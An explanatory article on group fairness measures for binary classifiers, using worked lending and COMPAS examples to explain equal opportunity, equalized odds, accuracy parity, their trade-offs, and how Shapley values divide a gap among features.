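# Equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity: measuring gaps between groups and attributing them to features

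## What do the three measures compare?

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity are fairness measures for systems that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or refuse. Each measure compares how often the system classifies people correctly or incorrectly in two groups, and the difference between the groups is the gap. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016), written at the same time, proposed a family of error-rate comparisons that includes accuracy parity. Later researchers devised methods for dividing a gap among the system's inputs to find out where it comes from.

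### One lender, two groups

A classifier takes a person's features X (income, past debts, years in the job) and computes a score f(x), usually the probability that the person's true label Y is 1. The label 1 is the favourable one, which for a lender means that the applicant would repay. The lender picks a threshold, and the decision Ŷ is 1 (an approval) if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The group A, also 0 or 1, stands for a characteristic such as sex or race, which may or may not be among the features. Leaving it out does little to make the scores independent of group because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the remaining features often predict it.

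Each applicant falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix, depending on the decision and the label. Here are the counts for a hypothetical lender with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 28 | 48 |

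The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose true label is 1, is 0.60 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0.

Equal opportunity holds when both groups have the same true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A). Of the applicants who would repay, this lender approves 48 out of 60 in group 1 and 24 out of 40 in group 0. The rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.20. The gap is always group 1's rate minus group 0's, so its sign shows which group has the higher rate.

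Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence of Ŷ and A conditional on Y. For binary labels and decisions, this means that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A). The lender approves 12 of the 40 defaulters in group 1 and 12 of the 60 in group 0, so the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.20. Equalized odds therefore has two gaps, 0.20 in true positive rates and 0.10 in false positive rates.

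Accuracy parity holds when the share of correct decisions, P(Ŷ=Y | A), is the same for both groups. The lender decides correctly for 76 applicants in group 1 and 72 in group 0, so the accuracy gap is 0.04. Zafar and colleagues state the same condition using the overall misclassification rate, which changes only the sign of the gap.

Demographic parity does not use the label. It requires equal approval rates, P(Ŷ=1 | A), across groups. Here the rates are 0.60 and 0.36, a gap of 0.24. Demographic parity is relevant here because *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) and *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021), which present two of the main attribution methods, develop them for demographic parity first and then extend them to the other measures.

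Some papers use other names for these measures. Pan and colleagues call equal opportunity "equalized opportunity", as does *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018). Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) call equalized odds "separation" in *Shapley meets Rawls*.

### The gaps as differences of averages

A rate is an average of zeros and ones, so each gap is a difference between two conditional expectations:

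- Equal opportunity gap: E[f | Y=1, A=1] − E[f | Y=1, A=0]
- False positive rate gap: E[f | Y=0, A=1] − E[f | Y=0, A=0]
- Accuracy gap: E[Yf + (1−Y)(1−f) | A=1] − E[Yf + (1−Y)(1−f) | A=0]
- Demographic parity gap: E[f | A=1] − E[f | A=0]

The expression inside the accuracy gap is the weight that the classifier puts on a person's true label. For someone who would repay, Y is 1, so the second term vanishes and f remains. For a defaulter, the first term vanishes and 1−f remains. This form makes attribution possible. If a method can divide one person's f among the features, then averaging over the people in each group and subtracting one group's result from the other's divides the gap among the features too.

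In these formulas, f can be either the hard decision Ŷ, which gives the gaps in the table, or the score. If f is the score, E[f | Y=1] is the average score of the people who would repay. This equals their approval rate if the lender approved applicants at random with probability equal to their score, so that someone with a score of 0.7 had a 70% chance of approval. Begley and colleagues call such rates expected rates, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) uses the term "generalized" for false positive and false negative rates computed from scores in this way.

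The two versions can produce gaps of different sizes and even opposite signs. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.5, and in both groups every approved repayer scores 0.7 and every refused repayer scores 0.4. The average score among repayers is then 0.64 in group 1 and 0.58 in group 0, so the gap is 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the decisions. If the approved repayers instead scored 0.6 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 0, the decisions would stay the same, but the averages would be 0.56 and 0.70 and the gap would be −0.14, in favour of group 0.

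Which version to use depends on what people receive. A lender with a fixed threshold either approves or rejects each applicant, so the gap in decisions is the one that affects applicants. The score version makes more sense when different users will apply different thresholds, but it is a weak guarantee even then. Hardt and colleagues show that a score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold if it is independent of the group, given the label. Equal average scores are a much weaker condition, because two groups can have the same average but very different distributions of scores.

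One can also compare groups by a ratio. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit, gives both a ratio and a difference for demographic parity. Its difference is the highest group's value minus the lowest group's, so it is unsigned. A signed difference suits attribution better because it splits naturally into a sum of positive and negative parts.

### Whose errors count

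A perfect classifier would approve exactly the people who would repay, which in the example means 60 applicants in group 1 and 40 in group 0. All the gaps that depend on Y would be zero, but the demographic parity gap would be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious defect of demographic parity that it rules out such a classifier. They also point out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, at equal rates. Under the measures that condition on Y, approval rates can differ between groups if the difference follows from a difference in repayment.

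Equal opportunity is more permissive. It places no condition on defaulters, so a lender can satisfy it and still approve defaulters from one group far more often than from the other. It protects people who would repay but are refused, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues accordingly connect it with rewarding merit and effort. Zafar and colleagues suggest that courts deciding on pretrial detention might equalize false positives, since jailing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, while lenders might equalize false negatives. Both suggestions are equal opportunity if 1 stands for the favourable outcome. They name different errors because "positive" means jail in one case and a loan in the other.

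Equalized odds also covers borrowers who default, which can reduce a lender's profit sharply. Hardt and colleagues analyzed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender makes money on a borrower only when the chance of no default is at least 82%. Using one threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black borrowers who would not default then had a much harder time getting a loan than white borrowers who would not default. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds kept less profit than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and under equalized odds the lender cannot take advantage of those better predictions. It has to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

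Hardt and colleagues count this cost as a point in favour of their measures. A lender that maximizes profit may refuse most of a small group because it cannot tell who in that group will repay, so the applicants suffer for what the lender doesn't know. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, which then has an incentive to pay for better data. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that better data are available.

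Accuracy parity doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Suppose a lender makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each group. In group 1, all ten are loans to people who default, while in group 0, all ten are refusals of people who would have repaid. Accuracy parity holds, but few applicants in group 0 would consider this fair. The measure is better suited to cases where both kinds of error cause a similar inconvenience. Fairlearn gives varying accuracy in face recognition as an example of a quality-of-service harm, which it distinguishes from withholding an opportunity.

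The best-known real case concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica called these errors false positives, but they are false negatives when low risk is the favourable decision. On that definition, ProPublica's counts give a gap (white minus black) of about 21 percentage points in the true positive rate and only about 3 in accuracy.

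Not everyone agrees that such rates measure fairness at all. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper subtitled "against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness", considers a defendant who was rated high-risk, had no new arrest, and complains that the unequal rates show he ran a greater risk of this mistake than a white defendant did. The paper replies that the complaint ties "risk of error" to the wrong quantity. The rate is calculated only among people whose label turned out a certain way, and nobody knows who those people are when the decision is made. Differences in base rates alone can also make the rates unequal. These points count against treating a gap as a measure of what any one person was owed. They count less against using it as a warning, which is the only use Hardt and colleagues propose, since they hold that neither a violation nor a pass proves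 whether a system is fair.

### When the label is wrong

All of these comparisons except demographic parity depend on the recorded values of Y, so if those records are biased, the measured gaps will be too.

Arrest is the standard example. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out that evaluators of risk scores want to know who reoffends but observe only who gets arrested. In an invented example, two groups have 100 defendants each, of whom 60 will not reoffend and 40 will. A risk tool gives a low-risk rating to 80% of the non-offenders and 30% of the offenders in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds for actual offending. The police arrest all 40 offenders in group 0 but only 20 in group 1, half of those with each rating. The evaluator now sees 80 people in group 1 with no new arrest, of whom 54 (48 real non-offenders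 and 6 undetected offenders), or 67.5%, had a low-risk rating. The figure for group 0 is 80%, so the recorded equal opportunity gap is −0.125 although the true gap is zero.

Biased labels can also hide a real gap, which is more troubling. Suppose the tool gives low-risk ratings to only 67.5% of the non-offenders in group 0, the heavily policed group. The recorded gap then disappears, even though non-offenders in that group are 12.5 percentage points less likely to get a low-risk rating than those in the other group. On two real criminal justice data sets, Fogliato and colleagues found that even small biases in the labels can cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness analysis.

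Some data errors do not cause this kind of damage. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that had inflated the two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's data to 45.1%; the corrected rate is 36.2%. The correction hardly changed the false positive rate, the false negative rate or the overall accuracy. A rate computed only among reoffenders need not change when the sample contains too many of them, but it does change when some of them are labeled wrongly.

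Defenders of the measures mostly accept the objection and limit their claims. Hardt and colleagues tell users to choose a reliable target variable and examine how it came about, which they note is necessary for supervised learning in general. The choice makes a large difference in their own study. They used default on any account as the label because a more common outcome better illustrates the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity. At the common cutoff score of 620, that default rate is 18%, compared with around 2% for individual new loans. Zafar and colleagues reserve their error-rate measures for settings where someone can check whether past decisions were correct. Where the labels are merely earlier human judgments, as may be the case in hiring or lending, they consider it more suitable to compare outcomes, which is in effect demographic parity.

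*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes two worldviews, one in which the recorded labels are right and another in which the groups are really alike and the recorded differences are errors. The paper defends equalized odds as a limit on how far a classifier can amplify a disparity, but grants that neither worldview is likely to be true. So the defense works where the label is something a bank can look up, such as repayment, and is much weaker where the label is an arrest. For the cases in between, the procedure of Fogliato and colleagues seems the most useful. It involves assuming various amounts of label error in each group, recomputing the gap, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

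### Why divide a gap

A lender that finds a gap of 0.20 knows that something may be wrong, but not what to do about it. *On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), lists understanding the causes of unfairness and designing remedies among the purposes of explaining it. Pan and colleagues use the example of racial disparities in COVID-19, which would call for completely different policies if they came from genetic factors than if they came from poor access to health care. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, who divide gaps with Shapley values (a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result), give a reason for finding causes that is closer to the lender's problem. Suppose income raises approval rates for both men and women, but raises them more for men. Reducing the role of income then narrows the gap by lowering approval rates for both groups, with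 a larger drop for men. Suppose instead that marital status raises approvals for men and lowers them for women. Reducing its role also narrows the gap, but women gain approvals while men lose them. The gap is the same size in both cases, so a lender that knew only its size could not tell which of these effects a change would have.

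## When does closing one gap leave another open?

A lender that closes one gap between two groups often leaves another open, or even creates one, because the groups contain different shares of people who will repay. This is easiest to see in accuracy.

### Splitting the accuracy gap

Divide the applicants in group a by their true label. A share π_a would repay, and the lender is right about a fraction TPR_a of them (the true positive rate). The other 1−π_a would default, and the lender is right about a fraction TNR_a of those. TNR is the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate (FPR). So:

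Accuracy_a = π_a·TPR_a + (1−π_a)·TNR_a

For the lender with 100 applicants in each group, accuracy is 0.6×0.8 + 0.4×0.7 = 0.76 in group 1 and 0.4×0.6 + 0.6×0.8 = 0.72 in group 0.

To split the gap, write Δ for group 1's value minus group 0's. The difference between two products xy is the average x times Δy, plus the average y times Δx, as multiplying out confirms. Applying this rule to both products above and collecting the terms in Δπ gives an exact split:

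Accuracy gap = (average π)·ΔTPR + (1 − average π)·ΔTNR + Δπ·(average TPR − average TNR)

For the lender, the three terms are 0.5×0.20 = 0.10, 0.5×(−0.10) = −0.05 and 0.20×(0.70−0.75) = −0.01. They add up to 0.04. The lender recognizes repayers better in group 1 and defaulters better in group 0, and the accuracy gap is small because these two larger differences partly cancel.

The third term comes from the mix of people in each group. If the lender is better at recognizing repayers than defaulters, a group with more repayers gets more correct decisions. The size and sign of this term depend partly on convention. It would be −0.04 with group 1's base rate as the weight in the first two terms and group 0's rates in the third, and +0.02 with the roles reversed. Averaging treats the groups symmetrically, but the sign of such a small term means little. Base rates also leave a residual in some attributions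 of the accuracy gap to features or paths.

### Equalized odds without equal accuracy

Under equalized odds, the first two terms are zero, but the third can remain. Suppose a lender has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 in both groups, with base rates of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. Its accuracy is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 in group 1 and 0.27 + 0.49 = 0.76 in group 0. The gap of 0.06 is the difference in base rates (0.3) times the difference between TPR and TNR (0.2). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals TNR.

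The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes a proposition that a classifier satisfying equalized odds always has equal overall accuracy across groups. The example above is a counterexample, so the proposition needs one of the two conditions just given.

Two other papers reach results that seem to conflict but can both be right. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, show that when base rates are unequal, a classifier cannot in realistic cases satisfy both equalized odds and accuracy parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, present an algorithm meant to achieve both. In the split, the accuracy gap under equalized odds is the base-rate difference times TPR minus TNR, which equals the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. The gap therefore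 cannot exceed the base-rate difference times the sum of the two error rates, which in the example is 0.3×(0.3+0.1) = 0.12. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues trains the classifier to keep that sum small, which pushes the accuracy gap towards zero but usually not exactly to zero. On an imbalanced data set, it was the only method they compared that achieved accuracy parity, but it lost some overall performance.

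Equalized odds is harder to reconcile with demographic parity than with accuracy parity. A group's approval rate is π_a·TPR_a + (1−π_a)·FPR_a, so under equalized odds the demographic parity gap is Δπ·(TPR − FPR), or 0.3×0.6 = 0.18 in the example. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that this gap is zero only when base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions are useless. Better predictions can make the accuracy gap small, but they bring the demographic parity gap closer to the full difference in base rates.

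Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal error rates either, even if equal opportunity also holds. Suppose the base rates are again 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, and the lender approves 90% of repayers in both groups. It refuses 60% of defaulters in group 1 and 70% in group 0. Accuracy is then 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 in group 1 and 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78 in group 0. The lender satisfies both equal opportunity and accuracy parity, but it approves 40% of defaulters in group 1 and 30% in group 0.

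### Why equalized odds needs two numbers

The true positive rate and the false positive rate are calculated from different people, so either one can change while the other stays the same. But many users want a single number for equalized odds. The table shows the results of combining some pairs of gaps in three ways.

| TPR gap | FPR gap | Larger absolute gap | Mean absolute gap | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
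| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The original lender, in the first row, approves more repayers and more defaulters in group 1, much as if that group faced a lower threshold. The lender in the second row approves more repayers but fewer defaulters in group 1, so it is better at telling the two apart in that group. Better data on group 0 might help. The maximum and the mean are the same for both lenders, although the problems are different. The maximum also stays the same when only the smaller gap shrinks, as the first and fourth rows show. The mean falls in that case, but it can be the same for two moderate gaps as for one large and one small. The signed sum can be zero even when both gaps are large.

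For a pass-or-fail test, the maximum is the safest of the three because neither gap can exceed it. It is a poor starting point for attribution because it discards the gaps' signs, and a feature's contributions to the two gaps do not generally add up to a contribution to the maximum. Dividing the TPR gap and the FPR gap among features separately, and reporting both results, is better.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable predictions

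Lenders also want an approval to imply the same chance of repayment in both groups. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of approved applicants who repay, P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A), and predictive parity holds when it is equal across groups. The lender with equalized odds and base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 does not satisfy predictive parity. Per 100 applicants in each group, it approves 66 people in group 1, of whom 54 repay, and 48 in group 0, of whom 27 repay, so the PPVs are 0.82 and 0.56.

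Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves that such a conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The proof only requires counting approvals. Out of everyone in a group, a share π·TPR are approved repayers and a share (1−π)·FPR are approved defaulters. The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is also (1−PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives:

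FPR = π/(1−π) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ. The exception is perfect prediction, where PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

Chouldechova applied the result to COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica had criticized. Here the label 1 stands for reoffending, but the algebra is the same. The score approximately satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above, and the recidivism rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The odds of reoffending, π/(1−π), were therefore about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. A tool with equal predictive value that caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups would still have rated black non-reoffenders high-risk about 1.6 times as often as white non-reoffenders.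 ProPublica's figures for this error, 45% and 23%, have a ratio of nearly 2, so base rates could account for much but not all of the disparity. COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

Equal opportunity avoids this conflict because it does not constrain the false positive rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when base rates differ, provided the false positive rates also differ. If the original lender had a TPR of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.8 in both groups, its false positive rate would be 0.30 in group 1 and 0.13 in group 0.

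Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the label 1, and likewise for every other score. They also require that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. All three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so if repayers average y and defaulters average x in both groups, then π_a = π_a·y + (1−π_a)·x for each group. If the base rates differ, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. They also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

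This limit applies to human judges as much as to software. Ordinary training usually favours calibration over equal error rates. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, show that a score equal to the true probability of the label, given all the features and the group, satisfies the score version of predictive parity. A lender that predicts as well as it can should therefore expect error-rate gaps.

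### The infra-marginality objection

Some researchers conclude that those gaps are not evidence of unfairness. Their reason is infra-marginality, a problem that first arose in tests of human decisions. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) discuss a test that compares how often minority and white borrowers repay. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But discrimination concerns the people at the threshold for a loan (the margin), while repayment rates average over everyone above it, however far. The rates can therefore differ even when the lender applies a single standard.

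Error rates have the same weakness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) recounts an example in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs 10%. A court rates professionals as high risk and amateurs as low risk, whatever their group, so it treats any two thieves with the same risk identically. One group is mostly professionals and has a reoffending rate of 83%, while the other is mostly amateurs and has a rate of 17%. Even so, among people who do not reoffend, 53% of the first group are rated high risk, compared with 1% of the second.

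The court could equalize these error rates and still do better than guessing, although the review says that nobody could equalize them and keep any accuracy. It could rate about a third of the first group's professionals, chosen at random, as low risk, and about a third of the second group's amateurs as high risk. Both error rates would then be about 35% in both groups, and accuracy would fall from 90% to about 65%. However, the court would have to misjudge many people deliberately.

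Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make this central to their case against equal error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the defendants in the COMPAS data and assumed that detention is justified above a risk of 25%. The least harmful way to equalize the share of non-reoffenders detained in each group would require thresholds of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. (Their text assigns the 17% threshold to black defendants, but their argument only works if it applies to white defendants.) Some white defendants with a risk below 25% would be detained, and some black defendants with a risk above 25% would be released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that any resulting violence would fall mostly on the released defendants' own communities.

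In the later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use a medical example in which people's interests conflict less. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in a national survey had diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would include 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the white Americans without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that changing the thresholds to equalize these false positive rates would deny some higher-risk people a useful test and give some lower-risk people a pointless one. They also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit has unequal false positive rates.

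The objection also weakens the argument by Hardt and colleagues that lenders would respond to error-rate requirements by collecting better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalized the detention rates of non-reoffenders by making the predictions for black defendants worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk defendants and gave everyone in the merged group its average score, until the scores were barely better than random. Police could also lower a group's rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool would rate as low risk. The same number of people would be wrongly detained, but they would be a smaller share of the group's non-reoffenders. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) also discusses this problem.

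### Why people still compare error rates

Those who defend comparing error rates reply that errors harm people even if a difference in base rates explains the gap between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the people in a higher-scoring group who never reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. Chouldechova calculates the harm under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among non-reoffenders, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the long and short penalties times the difference in how often each group is rated high-risk. If the penalties were 12 months and none, ProPublica's rates would mean that black defendants who did not reoffend served an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not reoffend.

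Another reply, made in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), is that equalized odds penalizes systems that work well only for the majority. It does penalize a system that is worse at recognizing repayers in a minority group, but the experiment with degraded scores shows that a developer can also satisfy equalized odds by making predictions worse.

The case for a single threshold assumes that the scores estimate risk well for everyone and that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. They also show how a bank could discriminate using calibrated scores. Suppose black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with more defaults. A bank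 that looks only at the neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, can refuse nearly all black applicants, including many who would repay. Its scores would be calibrated and everyone would face the same threshold, but its equal opportunity gap would be large.

A large gap is a good reason to investigate such a bank, but an honest lender whose applicants differ in risk could have an equally large gap. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know which features produce the gap and whether the lender has ignored better ones.

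## How do Shapley values divide a gap among features?

To find out which features produce a gap, analysts usually divide each person's score among the features with Shapley values and then compare the groups. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. In a classifier, the features take the place of the players, and the amount divided is the difference between one person's score and the average score.

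### Dividing one person's score

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and past debts. With neither available, an applicant's score is 0.50. Income alone raises it to 0.70, debts alone to 0.60, and both together to 0.90. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.25. Debts add 0.10 if they come first and 0.20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to the total increase of 0.40.

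For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n−|S|−1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The value function v(S) is the score when only the features in S are available, so the second bracket is how much adding feature i to S changes the score. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half.

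Two properties of Shapley values matter for gaps. The values always add up to the score with all features minus the score with none. They are also linear, so multiplying the value function by a number multiplies every feature's share by the same number.

A trained model cannot run with an input missing, so the value function has to put something in its place. The common choice is to fill in absent features from the overall data:

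v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]

Here x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, and X′ is a person drawn at random from everyone in the data. The value of income alone is the average score the applicant would get by keeping their income and taking on each other person's debts in turn. With no features available, v is the population mean score μ, and with all of them it is the applicant's actual score. One person's contributions therefore add up to f(x) − μ. Begley and colleagues remark that it would be more natural to draw X′ from people who resemble the applicant. Others retrain the model without the absent features, which can change the results.

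An exact calculation must evaluate every subset of the features, and twelve features already have 4,096 subsets. Begley and colleagues used a random sample of subsets instead.

### From scores to gaps

In 2020 Scott Lundberg added the step that turns these individual explanations into an explanation of a gap. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the documentation for a popular software package that calculates Shapley values, sets it out. One averages each feature's Shapley values within each group and subtracts:

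Contribution of feature i = E[φ_i | A=1] − E[φ_i | A=0]

Each group's average contributions add up to its mean score minus μ. Since μ is the same for both groups, subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels μ and leaves the demographic parity gap in scores. Restricting both averages to people who would repay gives the equal opportunity gap, and restricting them to defaulters gives the false positive rate gap.

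Begley and colleagues get the same result by multiplying each person's score by a weight before calculating any Shapley values. In this report's notation, the weight is 1/P(A=1) for a member of group 1 and −1/P(A=0) for a member of group 0. If group 1 makes up a fifth of the applicants, its members get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets −1.25. Averaging the weighted scores over all applicants gives group 1's mean score minus group 0's. The weight depends on the person's real group, even when the value function replaces their sex with somebody else's.

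Because Shapley values are linear, multiplying the score by the weight multiplies each feature's Shapley value by the same weight. A feature's contribution is again the difference between its average Shapley values in the two groups, so the two methods agree exactly if they use the same score and fill in absent features in the same way. Begley and colleagues mainly add a proof that the gap can serve as the team's earnings.

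To extend the method to equalized odds, they replace each group's share of the population with its share of the people who have a given label, and average over those people only. They do this once for each label. For repayers, the contributions add up to the gap in true positive rates. For defaulters, they use the probability of the correct label, so the contributions add up to the gap in true negative rates, and reversing their signs gives the false positive rate gap. (Their appendix describes the version with repayers alone as "equality of odds", but this is equal opportunity.)

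The choice of score matters more than the choice between the two methods. Begley and colleagues divide gaps in probabilities, while Lundberg divides gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Suppose half of group 1 has a probability of 0.01 and the other half has 0.90, while everyone in group 0 has 0.40. Group 1 then has a higher mean probability (0.455 compared with 0.40) but lower mean log-odds (−1.2 compared with −0.4). A feature could then appear to help group 1 on one scale and hurt it on the other. A lender can defend probabilities more easily because their averages are the expected rates that the fairness measures compare.

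### Finding errors planted in simulated data

The true causes of a gap are unknown in most real data, so Lundberg tested the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them women. Four hidden traits determined who defaulted: income size, income stability, spending restraint and consistency. The model's only inputs were job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women were alike in every respect, and when the data had no errors, the model gave them nearly equal average risk scores.

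Lundberg then introduced errors into the data. Lowering women's reported income by random amounts of up to $30,000 raised their predicted risk of default, and removing some of their late payments from the records lowered it. In both cases, the contribution of the altered feature accounted for the resulting difference in predicted risk.

Errors in the labels were harder to trace. When Lundberg recorded 30% of women as defaulters instead of 40%, no gap appeared, because none of the four features distinguished women from men, so the model could not learn the error. Lundberg then added a fifth feature, a score for purchases of "brand X", which was correlated with sex but unrelated to repayment. The model used it to give women lower risk scores, and the Shapley values attributed the whole gap to it. An investigator who checked the brand X scores for measurement errors would have found none, because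 the error was in the labels.

Lundberg addressed this by adding sex to the model, purely for diagnosis. In a run with errors in both the default labels and women's job histories, the part of the gap attributed to brand X shifted to sex, while the part attributed to job history stayed there. Lundberg concluded that the first part came from biased labels and the second from a biased feature. The inference is safe in the simulation because men and women default equally often there. In real data, the sex feature would also absorb any true difference in default rates that the other features miss. The test can therefore show that brand X is a stand-in for sex, but showing that the labels are wrong requires outside evidence.

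The same problem arises in the simplest case, where women's income is under-reported. Reported income would make the same contribution if women in the simulation really earned less, and Lundberg says the explanation cannot distinguish the two situations. They call for different remedies, because raising women's recorded incomes would make the model fairer and more accurate if those incomes were under-reported, but would falsify the records if women really earned less.

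### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a linear model gives the score f = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is time in the current job, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When a feature joins a coalition, the person's own value replaces the population average. Because the model is linear, this changes the score by the same amount whatever order the features join in. The feature's Shapley value is therefore its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average, which for income is 0.5(x₁ − E[X₁]).

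Suppose that repayers average 0.8 for income and 0.5 for job time in group 1, and 0.6 and 0.7 in group 0. The population averages disappear in the subtraction, leaving:

- Income: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.10
- Job time: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.06
- Equal opportunity gap: 0.65 − 0.61 = 0.04

Income favours group 1 by 0.10, but job time favours group 0 and offsets most of that advantage, leaving a gap of 0.04. A lender that looked only at this gap might wrongly conclude that its features treat the groups much alike. If the lender removed job time from the formula and changed nothing else, the gap would grow to 0.10.

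Cancellation can be complete. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, describe a model that simply adds two features. The first averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, and the second does the reverse, in such a way that the total has exactly the same distribution in both groups. Demographic parity holds perfectly, although the features contribute −4 and +4 to the gap. (Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own average instead of the overall one, which makes these contributions vanish, but their conclusion that the explanations differ between groups holds either way.)

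They regard this as a failure of equal treatment, which by their definition requires the Shapley values to have the same distribution in both groups. That seems too strict, because the model applies the same formula to everybody and the groups differ only in where their strengths lie. A lender that values both income and a steady job has done nothing obviously wrong if one group tends to have higher incomes and the other steadier jobs.

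Cancellation is more worrying when one of the contributions comes from an error. In Lundberg's run with two planted errors, under-reported defaults made women look safer and under-reported job histories made them look riskier, so the overall gap was too small to detect. But the errors did not cancel for every woman. Women who had not shopped at brand X were affected only by the second error, so their credit scores were lower than they should have been.

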